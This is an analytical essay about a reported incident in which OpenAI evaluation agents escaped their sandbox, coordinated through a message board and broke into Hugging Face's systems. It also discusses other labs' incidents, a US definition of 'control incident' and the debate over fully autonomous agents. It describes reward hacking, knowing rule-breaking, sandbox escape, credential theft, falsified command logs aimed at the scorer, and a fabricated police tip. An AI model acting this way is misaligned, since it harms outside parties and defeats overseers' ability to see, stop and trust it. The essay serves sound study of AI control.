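Accounts of the incident give different start dates because they count different events. Agents in earlier training runs had already reached the internet in May. OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July after a two-day pause, and the escape behind this attack is best dated to 8 July, when agents got online again. Hugging Face's reconstruction, as Dubach summarises it, begins on 9 July with the first action the company could recover. The breach of Hugging Face is best dated to 11 July, when the agents entered its production systems, which run its live service.

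Over the next three days, according to OpenAI, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face. They took credentials, a limited amount of internal data and four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from a single worker to administrative access across several clusters of machines. They also used accounts or systems belonging to customers of two other companies.

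At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all 11 that the investigators' AI had identified as the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but suspect an outside process killed them. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and said it had reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 19 July, agents in further tests broke into parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure and set off an alert. Staff began stopping the test runs five and a half hours later. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed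 it had already replaced two of them because of the breach.

That day, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and the models derived from it. The attack on Hugging Face had ended 12 days earlier, stopped by an unexplained shutdown and the company's own staff.

### What was wrong with the goal

In its summary of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI calls the agents' actions misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. OpenAI wanted to measure a skill within set limits, but the agents pursued a passing score. Lack of skill doesn't explain the attack, because a more capable agent with the same goal would have broken in sooner.

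This looks like the incomplete goals that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model, with other people's systems left out of the goal. But unlike a baker's agent that knows nothing about allergens, these agents often recognised that they were breaking the rules and gave that too little weight. One of them reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

Training had encouraged this. In one training task, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it exactly, and earned a reward. In another, an agent had to make a post show a particular update time, but the interface it was given had no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time, and again earned a reward. OpenAI reviewed past training runs that had contributed to the research model and found that cheating had become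 more common as training went on.

The agents' willingness to help each other is harder to explain as an attempt to earn points. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks. One let others persuade it to end its run early, although it had a very large budget left. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate in some settings, and the habit may have carried over. Many of the volunteers also believed that their own score was already lost. If so, they had little to lose by helping.

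### Which powers people lacked

OpenAI's staff didn't lack the same power throughout, and for some of the time they had the power they needed.

| Date | What happened | What people could do |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in training left each other notes and reached the internet | An internal team saw some of this |
| 27 June | An alert led staff to agents using the package server to communicate | Staff could stop the test, but on-call responders advised that this wasn't required |
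| 5–7 July | The agents' activity crashed the server, and OpenAI rebuilt it and restarted the tests | Staff stopped the activity for two days, but the leaders in charge didn't grasp the importance of the message board |
| 8–13 July | Agents reached the internet again and attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI didn't notice, and no action needed a person's approval |
| 19–20 July | A new alert exposed the agents | Staff could see the agents and stop them, but not undo what they had done |

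On 27 June, people had the information and authority to intervene. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI accepts that some could have led to an earlier response. This was passive loss of control, because the staff could have stopped the test.

The repair on 5 and 6 July closed the routes that the agents had used and erased their messages, but it did not change their aims. Within a day of the restart, the agents were back on the internet by another route. The research model was trained while the earlier message board existed, and OpenAI thinks this probably made it more obvious to the agents that they could build a new one.

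Nobody approved the agents' individual actions because the sandbox was meant to make approval unnecessary. That is a reasonable way to run a test if the sandbox works, but once agents got out, they could act on outside systems without anyone's approval. They went from first foothold to administrative access in 13 hours, so even a daily check could have come too late. Hugging Face could replace the stolen credentials, but it couldn't take back the copied data.

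The incident was also an active loss of control, because the agents worked around limits that people had set. Wijk and colleagues also found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which agents had falsified the record of a command they ran. All the cases they noticed were small trials aimed at the automated scorer, though a falsified record would mislead a human reader too. When Hugging Face revoked the agents' access, some decided to wait until it came back instead of working around the block.

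### What many agents added

Sharing discoveries makes a group of agents much more dangerous than the same agents working separately. Here is an illustration with an invented rate. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 0.1% chance of finding a way past some barrier. The probability that at least one finds it is

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰

or about 70%, whether or not the agents can communicate. If they can't, an average of 1.2 agents get through. If they can, one discovery lets everybody through, and the average is about 840.

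Pooling discoveries makes a far greater difference when an attack requires several of them. With three independent barriers, an isolated agent has to find a way through every one. The probability that any of the 1,200 agents does so is about one in 800,000. If the agents pool what they find, the probability that they get through all three barriers is 0.7³, or 34%.

Communication also let the group learn things that no single agent could. A run ends when an agent submits its answer, so an agent can't normally observe its own scoring. Some agents left behind small programs that posted to the message board after their runs ended, and one of these programs revealed part of the command that starts the scorer. Other agents passed their notes to a successor before their budgets ran out, so their projects continued after they stopped.

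The agents could ask each other to hold off or veto each other's plans, but most of these checks were poor. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, received none and went ahead. This matches the OECD's medium level of autonomy, except that other agents held the veto instead of a person. Since nearly all the agents ran on the same model, they were likely to accept the same bad arguments.

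The test agents sometimes restrained each other or themselves. One suggested to the group that it email a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset, but ethical objections ended the plan. Another recognised the uploads to Hugging Face as malicious and refused to take part. But approval from other agents could make a bad act look acceptable. One test agent proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description. An AI agent working for the investigators later suggested that this was less worrying than it seemed, because the group had agreed to it.

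The group was not very efficient. Agents overwrote each other's work, acted on false theories and crashed their own machines. By 13 July they still hadn't found a general way to fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues find it hard to say how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much only distracted them, but an agent working alone could not have run some of the experiments.

### Other tests that went wrong

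Agents from other companies also acted outside their limits during tests, with less coordination. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave agents a cybersecurity challenge. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, reports that they took 19 unauthorised real-world actions across 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. Investigators found no resulting harm.

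The institute had allowed internet access on purpose and turned off some safeguards, so 10 in 122 does not show how often ordinary products fail. In the open-source case, the person who could refuse was a volunteer who had never agreed to take part in a test.

Anthropic's incidents began with human error. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left Anthropic's test machines connected to the live internet, while the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. One malicious software package ended up on a security vendor's systems and on 14 others. An agent that attacks a real company because its operators have told it the company is simulated may be doing what they want, as far as it can tell. The gap between what people wanted and what happened then comes mostly from the false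 information, not the agent's goal.

The article is by a co-founder of Mitiga, a security company that sells protection against such attacks. He counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, and he believes the true number is over 80. About half reached somebody outside the company. The affected systems included Australia's Medicare portal and US State Department forms.

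Some of these outsiders waited more than two months to find out. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach there, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach that its Gemini model had caused in May. In July, one of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a fabricated tip that went undetected for 72 days.

### The definition of a control incident

On 16 October 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and National Security Agency (NSA) named this kind of event an "SI control incident" in a document. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that SI stands for "super intelligence", the term a recent executive order requires US agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence".

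National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reproduces the definition of a control incident, which occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise policies, controls or security measures. The operator must have imposed these, explicitly or implicitly, to define the scope of the task or to ensure human oversight. An event that was about to lead to a control incident, or could foreseeably have led to one, but did not, is a "near-miss".

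"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action, so it is not a control incident if an attacker tricks an agent with a hidden instruction. This definition separates misuse from misalignment, and incident databases would be more useful if they did too. In a control incident the AI system is the source rather than the target, as it may be in ordinary cybersecurity.

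The Hugging Face attack clearly meets the definition, but parts of it are awkward to classify. Many agents joined after another agent assigned them a job. That agent was neither their operator nor obviously an adversary, so their actions presumably count as uninstructed. The Anthropic cases are harder to classify because an agent could have followed its instructions and still broken into a real company, if its operators told it to attack a target that they wrongly described as simulated.

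The document also recommends ten voluntary practices. Before restarting agents after an incident, operators should check that monitoring, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Senior leaders should also be satisfied with the level of risk. OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, before the leaders responsible for incident response understood what the message board meant.

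The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents. The TechRadar contributor objects that none of the outside victims was training or evaluating agents when an agent reached it. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans further guidance, including on autonomous agents. Participants at the workshop that informed those plans warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond.

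### A warning shot, or an artefact of the tests

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, has set out three conditions for an incident like the one at Hugging Face: a misaligned goal, the capability to act on it, and an environment that permits it. All three were present in July. The agents' goal was to pass the test by almost any means, they could find previously unknown flaws, and their sandboxes shared a server with a route to the internet. In the Anthropic cases, the environment contributed more and the goal may have contributed less. Removing human checks also makes an environment more permissive, which is one way that losing control could compound misalignment.

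Some safety researchers regard the Hugging Face incident as a warning shot, a failure that does limited harm but shows that a worse one is possible. Others are more cautious. After the gym-booking case, the computer scientist John Thickstun warned against seeing "rogue AI" in every incident. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident an outlier that depended on impossible tasks, long persistence and messages from other agents.

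Carreira's observation is compatible with the warning. An agent that means no harm can still take a company's credentials because they might help it pass a test. Outside benchmarks, too, users often give agents tasks that are impossible because a link is broken or a permission is missing. But the tests were unusual in other ways, so they don't show how often a deployed agent would do the same.

A test without safeguards can show what a model is able to do and that it will break a rule in at least some conditions. It can also expose a weak sandbox, as this one did, but it can't show how common the behaviour is with safeguards on. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software from its ChatGPT product. This result is encouraging, but it comes from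 the company's own tests. Those tests varied the agent's instructions and software, not the amount of human control, so they don't show whether losing control makes misalignment more harmful.

OpenAI also ran its coding product's automated reviewer on some of the agents' recorded actions, and in preliminary experiments it would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. But no reviewer was checking the agents when they took those actions. The same agents spent days looking for ways around a scorer they only imagined, so they might also have tried to get around a real reviewer.

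## Should any agent run with no human control?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face acted for days without anyone's approval, but OpenAI's staff still had the power to stop them. In their 2025 paper on fully autonomous agents, Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers should not build agents over which people keep no control at all. They don't set the argument out in steps, but it amounts to this:

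1. Agents will sometimes depart from what people want.
2. Human control catches some of these departures.
3. Giving up all control removes that protection.
4. No benefit requires giving up all control.
5. So developers should not build fully autonomous agents.

Few people would now dispute that agents sometimes do things people don't want. People mostly disagree about how many of these failures human control catches, and whether any worthwhile benefit requires giving up that control entirely.

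### How Mitchell and colleagues ranked the risks

Mitchell and colleagues searched research papers, product pages, industry surveys, case studies and news articles for statements about what agents are, what they can do, and what good and harm they bring. They used these statements to draw up a list of 14 values, such as privacy and efficiency, and considered how greater agent autonomy would affect each one.

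"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" concludes that risk rises with autonomy for nine values: accuracy, consistency, flexibility, humanlikeness, privacy, safety, security, trust and truthfulness. It predicts that more autonomy will bring both benefits and risks for assistiveness, efficiency, equity, relevance and sustainability.

This method shows whether more autonomy helps or harms each value, but not by how much. It therefore can't show whether a loss of privacy outweighs a gain in efficiency, or whether the last step to full autonomy adds more risk than the earlier steps. Some of its ratings are also weakly supported. For example, the paper marks humanlikeness as a risk that grows with autonomy, but its explanation is that even the simplest systems carry that risk.

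The best reason for developers to stop just short of full autonomy is that people can limit an agent's mistakes only while they can still stop it. A steady rise in risk wouldn't explain why they should stop there and not one level earlier. In the check-interval model, giving up that last control turns a long interval between checks into one that never ends.

Mitchell and colleagues report "no clear benefit of fully autonomous AI agents", but they also expect agents to offer more help at each higher level of autonomy, and they allow that more autonomous agents might find environmental solutions that people did not foresee. To show that full autonomy adds no benefit, they would need to compare it with the level just below, and their review doesn't do this.

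### What counts as fully autonomous

The paper defines full autonomy in three ways. In its table of levels, the term means writing and running new code. In its introduction, it means doing so "beyond predefined constraints". In its sentence about compounding, it means the absence of all human control.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that an agent with complete freedom to write and run code might override the people in charge. That is plausible, but an agent that might escape control is different from one that nobody controls.

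The choice of definition determines what developers would have to give up. Ordinary coding agents routinely write and run new code, so under the table's definition, the paper's objection covers products that many programmers already use under supervision. The introduction's definition excludes agents that stay within their constraints, but developers may not know in advance which agents will do so. OpenAI's test agents got past their constraints, so by this definition the company had built fully autonomous agents without meaning to.

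*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) reaches nearly the same conclusion from a different definition. The paper uses a 1990 scale with three levels of autonomy: achieving objectives that someone has set, adapting to changes in the environment, and developing one's own objectives. It defines an AI system as fully autonomous if the system operates at the third level without responsible human oversight.

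The definition used by Adewumi and colleagues leaves out some of the cases that worry them most. A weapon that searches for and attacks a fixed type of target has not developed its own objective, even if nobody can recall it. Yet they say that an autonomous weapon at the middle level, without responsible oversight, is enough to threaten human existence, so their argument also applies to systems outside their definition.

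"AI Must Not Be Fully Autonomous" gives 12 arguments, but several, including those about job losses and social bias, apply to AI at any level of autonomy. Another relies on OECD data in which reported AI incidents stayed below 100 for about seven years, then rose to more than 600 from February 2023. Those figures count incidents in the news, and such reports would rise as more people used AI and as press interest grew after the launch of ChatGPT. The figures also don't separate supervised systems from unsupervised ones.

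The premises of the argument against full autonomy are about control, so the argument is strongest if "full autonomy" means that people keep none of the four powers (to see, approve, stop and undo). Under that definition, the argument would allow a well-supervised coding agent but rule out a much simpler agent that nobody can stop.

### When human control makes things worse

People also make mistakes, block correct actions, and use the systems they control to do harm. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, warns of "excessive human control" as well as excessive automation. He points to devices that save lives by taking control away from people. An ignition interlock keeps a drunk driver from starting a car, and Positive Train Control keeps train drivers from speeding around curves.

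A simple calculation shows when it is worth having a person approve an agent's actions. Let h be the share of actions that are harmful, c the share of harmful actions the person catches, and f the share of good actions the person wrongly refuses. If H is the cost of a harmful action and L is the cost of losing a good one, approval helps when

h × c × H > (1 − h) × f × L

As an invented example, suppose 1 in 1,000 of an agent's actions is harmful, and a person who reviews each action catches half of the harmful ones and wrongly refuses 3% of the good ones. Requiring approval is then worthwhile only if a harmful action does at least 60 times as much damage as wrongly refusing a good one. That is likely if the agent can delete a customer database, but not if it is choosing the order of slides in a presentation. Counting the reviewer's time would raise the threshold.

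Human error is therefore a good reason not to make people approve everything, but it doesn't justify giving up all control. Even with the interlock, the car stays under human control. The interlock moves one decision from the driver to the engineers and lawmakers who set the alcohol limit, and they can change the limit if it turns out to be wrong.

Misuse is a harder problem, because a malicious owner wants control of the agent. An agent that took no orders would refuse to help a thief who gained access to it later, but if a thief set its goal at the start, nobody could correct that goal afterwards. Mitchell and colleagues also describe how an outsider might hijack an agent to steal confidential information, then use the information to damage the owner's finances and find more victims. To stop this, someone has to be able to interrupt the agent.

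Less autonomy doesn't guarantee safety. The study of 695 incidents found the same kinds of failure among closely supervised agents and more independent ones. A ban on full autonomy would not have prevented most of the failures in that study. Mitchell and colleagues claim only that semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance of risk and benefit.

### Tasks that are too fast or too far away

Some tasks leave no time for a person to step in. Shneiderman lists airbags, anti-lock brakes, pacemakers, implanted defibrillators and defensive weapons as examples. If these devices are useful only because they act without people, they seem to be counterexamples to the claim that no benefit requires giving up all control.

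His own answer starts from a criticism of how engineers have usually described automation. In 1978, Sheridan and Verplank published a ten-level scale that runs from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human. A single scale like this implies that more automation always means less human control. Shneiderman treats them as two separate dimensions:

| | Low automation | High automation |
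|---|---|---|
| High human control | Bicycle, piano | Camera |
| Low human control | Mousetrap, land mine | Airbag, pacemaker |

A modern camera sets its focus and exposure automatically, but the photographer decides what to photograph and can delete the result. Shneiderman thinks designers of complex systems should usually aim for this combination of automation and human control. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) restates this and adds that the right balance depends on context, such as whether a task needs quick automatic action or gives people a chance to learn.

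The two dimensions are not fully independent, though. If an agent takes 6,000 actions an hour and a person needs ten seconds to judge each one, the person can approve only 360 an hour. Either the agent slows down or most of its actions go ahead without approval. The other three powers slow the agent much less, because a person can monitor a fast agent through its records, stop it between actions, and reverse some of what it did.

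This is also how people control most of the fast devices on Shneiderman's list. Nobody approves an airbag before it fires, but a manufacturer can recall a faulty model. A doctor can change a pacemaker's settings. Shneiderman says such devices need extensive testing before use and monitoring afterwards, so that designers can improve them. He also notes that automated trading has caused losses of billions of dollars within minutes, but market managers can often use good records to repair the damage.

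These powers are only useful if people know about them. Shneiderman's example of excessive automation is the MCAS flight-control system on the Boeing 737 MAX, which relied on a single sensor to measure the angle of the plane's nose to the airflow. MCAS's designers believed the system could not fail, so the manual didn't mention it, and the airlines' pilots were not trained to switch to manual control.

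Distance is a stronger objection than speed. A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, so a rover has to avoid rocks on its own, though its controllers can send it a new plan the next day. An underwater vehicle that searches for mines in radio silence may have no contact until it surfaces. During that time, people can't see what it is doing, approve its actions or stop it, and they may not be able to undo the result. If the search is worth doing, some benefits require giving up all control for a while.

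It is easier to defend the weaker claim that no benefit requires people to give up control without setting limits first. The vehicle's operators can restrict it to one stretch of water, give it no explosives and fit a battery that lasts six hours. They then know the most it can do before they regain control.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose a similar exception, regarding full autonomy as undesirable unless an agent's power to affect the world is wholly contained and its capabilities are both very limited and reliably aligned with what people want. They rate that power from 0, for an agent that only observes, to 5, for one with near-complete control of a physical environment. Near-complete control of a simulated environment scores 3, partly because people can often reset a simulation.

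A program that plays a board game against itself on a sealed computer would probably meet all three conditions. But if people can reset the game, they still have the power to undo what the program did, so they haven't given up all control. The exception is therefore consistent with Mitchell and colleagues' conclusion, if full autonomy means that people lose all four powers. The exception is also hard to meet. OpenAI believed that its test agents were contained, and an operator can't know that containment is still working without some way of seeing what the agents do.

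### The best case for full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues consider several arguments for building fully autonomous agents. Some researchers hope to learn about human intelligence from "complete agents", or to use AI to offset human irrationality. Others expect that artificial general intelligence would be fully autonomous and could help with problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control even over such a system. Their reply is reasonable, but it mostly restates their conclusion, and they don't examine whether a system under some human control would still provide these benefits.

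Adewumi and colleagues discuss the argument that people are a bottleneck and that progress would speed up without them. They answer that removing people would leave them redundant and without a sense of value. That loss, even if real, might not outweigh the benefits of faster progress. A better reply is that most of the delay comes from waiting for approval. A company could let its agents work all night without approval and still be able to shut them down, losing almost no speed.

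They also consider Hooker and Kim's (2019) argument that a truly autonomous agent must be ethical. In this tradition, which goes back to Kant, to be autonomous is to act on principles that any rational being could accept. Adewumi and colleagues object that humans are autonomous and often behave badly. A defender could answer that people who behave badly are not acting autonomously in Kant's sense. But then we can't conclude from the argument that software running without supervision will be ethical, since it may not be autonomous in that sense either.

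Riesen (2022) makes a strong case for fully autonomous weapons that can "reliably adhere to the laws of war", because it accepts the standard that critics of such weapons care about. If a weapon mistook civilians for soldiers less often than human soldiers do, a person with a veto might cause more deaths than they prevented. The off-switch game gives the same result, because asking a person improves a decision only if that person is less likely to be wrong than the machine.

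Adewumi and colleagues object that Riesen doesn't say whose laws of war the weapon would follow or how anyone would verify its reliability. The first objection seems weak, since nearly every state has accepted the Geneva Conventions. The second is serious, because testers would need about 3,000 independent trials without an error to be 95% confident that a weapon makes fewer than 1 error in 1,000 decisions. The trials would also have to resemble the war in which an army uses the weapon, and an enemy will try to create conditions that the trials didn't cover.

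Even a perfectly reliable weapon would need someone who could recall it, because attacking enemy soldiers after a ceasefire is a crime even if the weapon identifies them correctly. Riesen's condition could justify letting the weapon fire without a person approving each shot, but it doesn't justify removing the power to stop it.

### Autonomous weapons

Mitchell and colleagues make their claim about compounding in a passage on weapons. A weapon that selects its own targets needs a measurable description of a target, which is a proxy objective. Suppose the description is "an adult carrying a rifle near the front line". That description also fits a farmer guarding sheep, or a soldier walking over to surrender. A person watching might notice the difference and call off the attack. If nobody can intervene, the weapon may repeat the mistake wherever it finds someone who fits the description, and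 nobody can undo the harm.

A weapon can be beyond human control without being intelligent. Once soldiers have buried a land mine and left, nobody sees who approaches it or decides whether it should explode. A system that shoots down incoming missiles may have only seconds to act, but its crew can still decide when to switch it on and what it may fire at. Such control doesn't always prevent disaster. Shneiderman cites the Patriot missile system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the Iraq War.

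The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). This would prohibit the rifle-seeking weapon and could allow missile defence. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) reports that the ICRC considers such rules more urgent now that AI systems have proved able to act beyond the control of their developers, testers and users.

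States discussed such rules in Geneva in November 2026, at a conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Farge (2026) reports in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* that around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. All 128 member states have to agree, so any one can block a decision. The previous month, 163 states had supported a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations.

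The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise that gives government experts two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said that a binding agreement was still possible. ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed to start negotiating one immediately. Three days later, the ICRC's president argued at the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of war beyond human control (Spoljaric, 2026, *ICRC president*).

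There may still be time for rules to make a difference. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots, no firm commitment* (2026) reports that, according to activists, armed drones able to strike targets independently have appeared in some conflicts, but that they are not yet widely used.

The talks also illustrate the objection that competitors may not hold back. Two rival countries might both prefer that people control the weapons on each side. But if each fears that the other will stop waiting for human approval, each has a reason to stop first. An agreement could solve this problem if states could verify it, but whether a person has to approve an attack may depend on a software setting that outsiders can't inspect. Some observers want a new process, outside the convention, in which one state couldn't block the rest. It could move faster, but its rules might not bind the countries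 that make most of the weapons.

Competition creates more pressure to give up some kinds of control than others. An army may gain speed by letting its weapons fire without approval, but it gains much less from giving up the ability to recall them, and weapons it can't recall could harm its own troops. The main exception is a weapon that has to work while the enemy is jamming its radio. Limits on area, target type and operating time matter most for these weapons because they still apply when the link is down.

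### The false missile warning

Mitchell and colleagues support their conclusion with a false warning of more than 2,000 Soviet missiles. Their text dates it to 1980, but their footnote cites an article about a 1979 scare. US warning systems produced serious false alarms in both years. In November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live system, and in June 1980, a faulty computer chip generated false missile counts. Their account mentions bomber crews, which fits the 1980 alarm, when crews started their engines. However, historical accounts have linked the figure of about 2,200 missiles to both alarms. So 1980 is probably right, though the passage may combine details of the two events.

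The uncertainty makes little difference to the argument, because either way people compared the warning with data from other sensors, which showed no attack. They had a second source of information and time to use it. Few people who approve an agent's requests have either. The case shows that human control can catch a catastrophic error, but we can't infer from one success how often it would. A computer with access to the same sensors might also have noticed the discrepancy.

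### What partial control keeps

People can let an agent act without approving every step and still keep the powers that matter most for a given task. Mitchell and colleagues recommend clear limits on what agents may do, reliable ways to override them, and methods for checking that they stay within their limits. Liu and Xu suggest matching the level of human control to the risk. Under their scheme, an AI system could handle routine data entry alone and moderate online content under supervision, but it would only support human decisions about surgery or weapons.

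Limited permissions work however fast an agent acts, because people set them before it starts. A narrower access token, for example, would have protected PocketOS's database. But permissions protect only against actions that somebody thought to restrict. The bakery owner could limit her agent's spending to 500 euros and still receive almond flour. Listing the few things an agent may do, such as buying from three approved mills, is safer than listing everything it may not do.

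Requiring approval before irreversible actions directs people's attention to where mistakes do the most harm. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, the share Anthropic estimated in its own sample, the agent that takes 6,000 actions an hour would need 48 approvals. At ten seconds each, those would take a person eight minutes. Someone other than the agent should decide which actions count as irreversible. A rule that covers every permanent deletion would have caught the command that wiped a user's drive partition, without relying on the agent's description of it.

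A stop also has to work without the agent's cooperation, which both the person's powers in the Oversight Game and the stop messages that the Meta director sent from her phone depended on. An operator can do this by keeping the stop on a separate system and giving the agent no credentials for it. The stop should cut off the agent's access to accounts and networks as well as its computing power, since copies or scheduled tasks might otherwise keep running. People need to test it regularly under the conditions in which they might have to use it.

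Finally, somebody has to be willing to stop the agent. If a hospital or a bakery can't function without its agent, the person in charge may hesitate while the damage grows. The baker who could no longer buy flour without her agent had this problem. If she had kept an account with a second mill and ordered from it by hand once a month, she could have stopped the agent as soon as something looked wrong.
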